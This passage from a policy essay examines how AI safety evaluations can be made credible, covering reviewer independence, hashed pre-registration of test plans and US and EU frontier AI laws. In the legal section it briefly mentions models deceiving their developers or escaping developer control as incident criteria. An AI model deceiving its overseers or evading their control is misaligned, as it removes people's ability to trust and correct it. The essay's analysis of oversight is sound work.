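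The Gujarat case suggests that consequences matter as well as procedures, since the factories answered to a regulator that could shut them down. An AI developer that receives a bad review may face press criticism and uncomfortable questions from customers, but a voluntary reviewer usually can't make it do anything. If METR had concluded in October that the risk was high, its agreement with Anthropic would have mattered less than whether the company's managers, or a government, chose to act.

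### Choosing, paying and dropping the reviewer

Gujarat's two systems and METR's November assessment differ in almost every term that could affect a reviewer's independence.

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | The factory | Random assignment | Anthropic, with METR's agreement |
| Who paid? | The factory | A central pool | Not Anthropic, though it gave METR free use of its models |
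| What did the reviewer see? | The factory, on three visits a year | The same | Internal data and about fifteen staff |
| Who controlled publication? | The auditor reported to the factory and the regulator | The same | METR, but Anthropic could redact private information |
| Could the company drop the reviewer? | Yes | No | Yes, at least for future reviews |

METR's arrangement is clearly better than the old system in Gujarat on payment. The risk of taking a client's money is familiar from finance, where companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings investors rely on. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

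However, refusing a fee doesn't make a reviewer fully independent. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions more easily than the operational one, because it can't do an embedded assessment without the company's data, systems and cooperation. A company could therefore put pressure on an evaluator without paying it anything, since losing this access would make the evaluator's work much less valuable. METR's account of the pilot shows that the need for good relationships can influence a review even without a threat.

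*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The refusal shows that even a government-backed reviewer may depend on a company's consent. It isn't evidence on its own that Anthropic feared the result, since the company might have objected to the timing or the terms. Anthropic also chose the other evaluators it announced in October, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A company that can choose among reviewers may find a lenient one, unless a law requires the audit and gives the choice to someone else.

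Random assignment would be harder for AI than for pollution. Gujarat had enough certified firms for its factories, but few organizations can assess the most capable AI models, and some of those specialize in a single danger. A public body could still choose a reviewer from a short list and pay it from a fund that every large developer pays into. The developer could object to a reviewer with a conflict of interest, such as one that also worked for a rival, but couldn't reject one for being too strict.

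Smaller changes wouldn't need a public body. METR already has the right to tell readers when a company has redacted evidence that matters. Evaluators could ask for a similar right to announce when a review has started and whether the company ended it early, without having to reveal confidential findings. Anthropic or OpenAI could still leave a review that was going badly, but the public would know, and a company with a good reason for leaving could explain it.

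## Fixing tests and publication before the results are known

If evaluators could announce when a review starts, readers would know to expect a result and could ask about it if it never appeared. Medicine applies the same idea to experiments through *pre-registration*, which means making a dated record of the planned tests and the criteria for judging them before anyone knows the results. The record can be public from the start, or secret at first as long as outsiders can verify it later.

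In the antidepressant trials, researchers needed the FDA's files to find the missing results. A public register lets anyone look for missing results. A 1997 law created the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that weren't registered at the outset. Each entry describes the trial's design and patients, and names a *primary outcome*, the measure researchers will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Researchers who name heart attacks as the primary outcome can't switch to cholesterol levels afterwards without leaving evidence.

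### Heart trials before and after registration

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined how results changed once registration became standard. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded all of them between 1970 and 2012, at more than $500,000 a year each.

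| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Treatment helped | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Treatment did harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main result afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, depending on how many of the 12 were among the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is very close to the earlier rate.

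However, every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin considered whether later trials had more often compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Drug companies gave money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favorable results more likely. Kaplan and Irvin found it harder to rule out improvements in ordinary care, since a new drug adds less when patients already get good treatment. The agency had also become more involved in running the trials.

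Easier goals in the earlier trials, such as lowering blood pressure instead of preventing deaths, can't explain most of the fall in the success rate. Going by the paper's tables, among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events, about seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge their data can't show that registration caused the change. Registration likely contributed, given the 12 trials with a positive result on another measure, but it is unclear how much.

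Registration also doesn't guarantee that results appear. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials that were legally required to report results on that site. Only 41% met the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported at all. But the register let the researchers count the missing results, which nobody can do for AI safety tests.

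### A procedure for AI tests

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol to expose selective reporting. Before collecting data, evaluators set their goals, methods and schedule, and file the plan in a repository that records the date. Their final report explains any departures from the plan.

For a company testing its own model, the procedure could work like this:

1. The company writes a plan listing every test, the exact version of the model, which safeguards will be on, the number of attempts, the scoring, and the result that would change its decision.
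2. It calculates a *cryptographic hash* of the plan, a short code that reveals any later change, and lodges the code with an outside registry that records the date.
3. It runs the tests and logs every one it starts, including those that crash.
4. It publishes the plan and every result, or its reason for withholding a particular one.
5. It labels any unplanned tests and explains any changes to the planned ones.

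A common kind of hash turns a file of any length into a code of 64 letters and digits. Changing a threshold in the plan from 30% to 35% produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan that produces the same code as the first. The company can therefore register the code while keeping dangerous test questions secret. When it later shows the plan to a reviewer or the public, they can recalculate the code and compare it with the one in the registry.

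A company could still cheat by filing ten plans with different thresholds and later revealing only the one that suits its results. The registry should therefore number each company's entries, and the company should eventually account for all of them. An outside registry also matters because a company could backdate a code kept in its own files. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when AI models can safely stop reasoning, discloses that its protocol was hashed before the evaluation but kept in the project's own files, so readers have to trust the researchers about the date.

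A hash also can't show whether the company had already run the tests privately. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. On 25 March 2026, the researchers registered their data, 11 ways of setting up the test and their rules for judging the results. They then applied the plan to six models released after that date, so they couldn't have known the results when they registered it. A developer could similarly register its safety plan before it finishes training a model.

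The log of every test prevents a company from repeating a test until it passes and then reporting only the pass. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for checking AI systems that do research, every confirmatory test started uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of the 15 planned runs had broken down four times. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers committed to recording the run as missing if it broke down again. It did, and they reported results from the other 14 runs.

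Registration also reduces the doubt that lets sellers in Dye's model hide bad news. A registry entry shows that the company planned to run the test, so a missing result becomes suspicious. This works best if companies have to register their tests. A company that can choose will register the tests it expects to pass, and readers still won't know whether it ran others.

### Thirteen problems out of 40

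Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a dangerous virus. On 1 March, before training ends, the developer files the hash of its plan for a test with 40 laboratory problems. Under the plan, it will switch off the model's refusals, give the model ten attempts at each problem, and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves at least 30% of the problems, the developer will add stronger safeguards before release.

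In May the model solves 13 problems, or 32.5%. The staff then discover that two of those 13 problems accidentally gave away the answer. Excluding them leaves 11 of 38, or 28.9%, which is under the limit. Without a registered plan, the company could publish only the 28.9% result and release the model without the extra safeguards.

With the plan, the company has to report 13 out of 40 and present the lower figure as a change. Readers would then want to know whether the staff had checked the 27 unsolved problems as carefully. Suppose a reviewer finds that misprints made three of them impossible to solve. Excluding those too leaves 11 of 35, or 31.4%, which is over the limit again. Correcting the test was reasonable, but the first correction had covered only the problems that counted against the model.

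During the test, an engineer notices that the model is surprisingly good at finding suppliers who don't check their customers. The plan doesn't mention this, so she designs a new test, and the system card reports the result under a separate heading for unplanned work.

### Reporting what nobody published

The *Evaluation Cards* proposal includes a checklist that covers several of these steps. Under it, evaluators should disclose whether anyone tested earlier versions of the model and left out the results, how they dealt with the "file-drawer" problem of unreported evaluations, and any hash of a plan they have kept private.

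The researchers also built an online tool that gathers published results. By June 2026 it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models. The tool has a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was empty for all 635 benchmarks. But the tool fills in most of its fields automatically from sources that rarely mention pre-registration, so the empty fields are weak evidence that nobody pre-registers. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has used pre-registration.

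The tool's more serious limitation is that it can only collect published results. It can show that a score lacks important details, but it can't detect a bad score that the company left out. Other testers can rarely fill this gap, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. A register of tests, recorded before their results are known, would show which results are missing.

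The researchers also warn that companies could use a well-completed card as evidence that a test was good, when it shows only that someone documented the test thoroughly.

### Dangers that nobody planned for

One objection is that tests fixed in advance will miss dangers nobody had thought of when the tests were chosen. OpenAI's tests before internal use, for example, missed failures that staff later saw in a model for very long tasks.

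But a plan only has to set a minimum. Pre-registration, as Carro and colleagues describe it, lets researchers depart from their plan and explore whatever they find, as long as readers can see which work they planned. Under the plan, the engineer who noticed the suppliers was free to investigate right away.

A company could still misuse the label by dismissing an alarming result as merely exploratory. Doctors are right to distrust a surprising success in a drug trial, because researchers who examine enough measures will find an improvement in one by chance, and patients might then take a useless drug. In safety testing, however, acting on a false alarm may delay a product by a few weeks, while ignoring a true one may get people killed. The company should therefore take precautions after an unplanned alarming result while it runs a proper follow-up test. It should distrust an unplanned reassuring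 result, just as doctors distrust a surprising success in a drug trial.

Pre-registration is less useful against a test that was too easy from the start. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wins extra convictions even though the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Carro and colleagues recommend inviting outsiders to comment before the test begins, which could help. The company would have to show them the plan itself, because a hash doesn't reveal its contents. If the plan is too dangerous to publish, the company could show it to an outside reviewer.

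### What the laws fix in advance

No major AI law yet requires this whole procedure, but several make companies commit to parts of it in advance. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes the negotiations behind that amendment, which brought the Act much closer to California's law. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach, and a voluntary code of practice details how developers can comply with it.

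| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if revenue exceeds $500 million a year | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must assess | Catastrophic risks, including from internal use | The same | Systemic risks, including through adversarial testing |
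| What they publish | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments and results at release | The same | Under the code, summaries where needed to address the risks; the regulator gets fuller reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
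| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | No annual audit, but the code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty for false statements | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the regulator |

The two American laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. Neither biased hiring software nor harm to teenagers' mental health would normally qualify.

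Within that definition, companies still make most of the important choices. The text from the New York State Legislature requires a framework to describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" but doesn't set any. The developer also chooses its tests and decides how to use outside experts. At release, it must summarize the assessments it made under its own framework, and it can do so in a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the same arrangement in California.

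A published framework is a loose form of pre-registration, because the company commits itself before it has a model's results. New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. But the company can also change the framework, and it then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, even if it releases a model in the meantime. A registered test plan would be harder to change unnoticed, since the old threshold would already be on record when the results came in.

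The rules on redactions are stricter than most companies' voluntary practice. A developer in New York must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions long after release.

New York's incident deadline also avoids the problem at General Motors, where the five days began only when a committee voted. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. But a bad test result usually isn't an incident. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the same condition in California's law. A company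 could therefore find alarming deception in its own tests and have nothing to report within 72 hours, although it might have to summarize the finding at release.

Earlier versions of both American laws were tougher. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the audits and, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature, also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made summaries of internal-use assessments confidential. New York dropped its audit requirement too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

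Illinois has since revived the idea in SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law otherwise resembles the other two and takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the audits' success will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and whether anyone checks their work.

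The European approach gives less information to the public and more to the regulator. Developers who sign the code send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can demand further documents and test a model itself, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Developers still choose many of their own tests and risk limits. They can also skip outside evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must comply with the Act in some other way.

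### When companies decide whether the law applies

A disclosure rule may reveal little if companies decide whether it covers them, as New York City's law on hiring software shows. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use an *automated employment decision tool* to get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The summaries should provide the kind of public evidence that Workday's privileged tests don't.

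But the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a CV can decide that the score wasn't the most important factor. Applicants can't see how the recruiters weighed it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that the law didn't cover their software. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which finding no documents doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

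Nearly all the published audits reported *impact ratios* above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so if a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a ratio of 0.7 also had a strong reason to conclude that the law didn't apply, because publishing the result could invite a discrimination lawsuit. The study can't separate these explanations.

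Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department responsible. The department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17. These were only potential violations, but the difference suggests that the city had missed many worth investigating.

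Frontier AI laws leave less room for this kind of argument because they use numerical thresholds for revenue and training computation. But outsiders can't measure the computation themselves, and developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. A dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and fall outside the American definitions. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

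### Whether penalties make statements more accurate

California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this encourages companies to avoid the subject, since they can't make false statements about it if they say nothing.

This objection is weaker under the laws, which require large developers to publish a framework and summarize their assessments, so they can't avoid the subject altogether. Both laws also exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. The objection is stronger for interviews and blog posts, where companies can still say nothing.

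When a company has to publish a document, it is more likely to be vague than silent. It could promise to "add safeguards if the model solves 30% of these problems" or to "add safeguards appropriate to the risk". The first promise is more useful to readers, but a prosecutor could prove that the company had broken it, while the second is almost impossible to break. A state that fines companies for not following their own frameworks, without specifying what the frameworks must promise, therefore gives companies a reason to promise less.

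There isn't yet good evidence that this has happened. Stelling and colleagues found many vague thresholds in 2025, before either law took effect, so the penalties can't have been the only cause. Comparing the same companies' frameworks before and after the laws would be a better test.

The fines are also small. In New York, they apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue. A lawsuit or a drop in the share price could cost far more.

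The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements without a special AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

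A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but the inquiry could let officials compare what companies told customers with what their staff knew, which readers of a system card can't do. The FTC's standard for deception also covers omissions that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. The heater brochure might fail that standard even though every sentence in it was true, because customers would probably assume that the 200 successful tests applied to a heater they had owned for two years.

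The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to stop, then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Companies can also withhold privileged documents from the FTC, which may include tests their lawyers commissioned.
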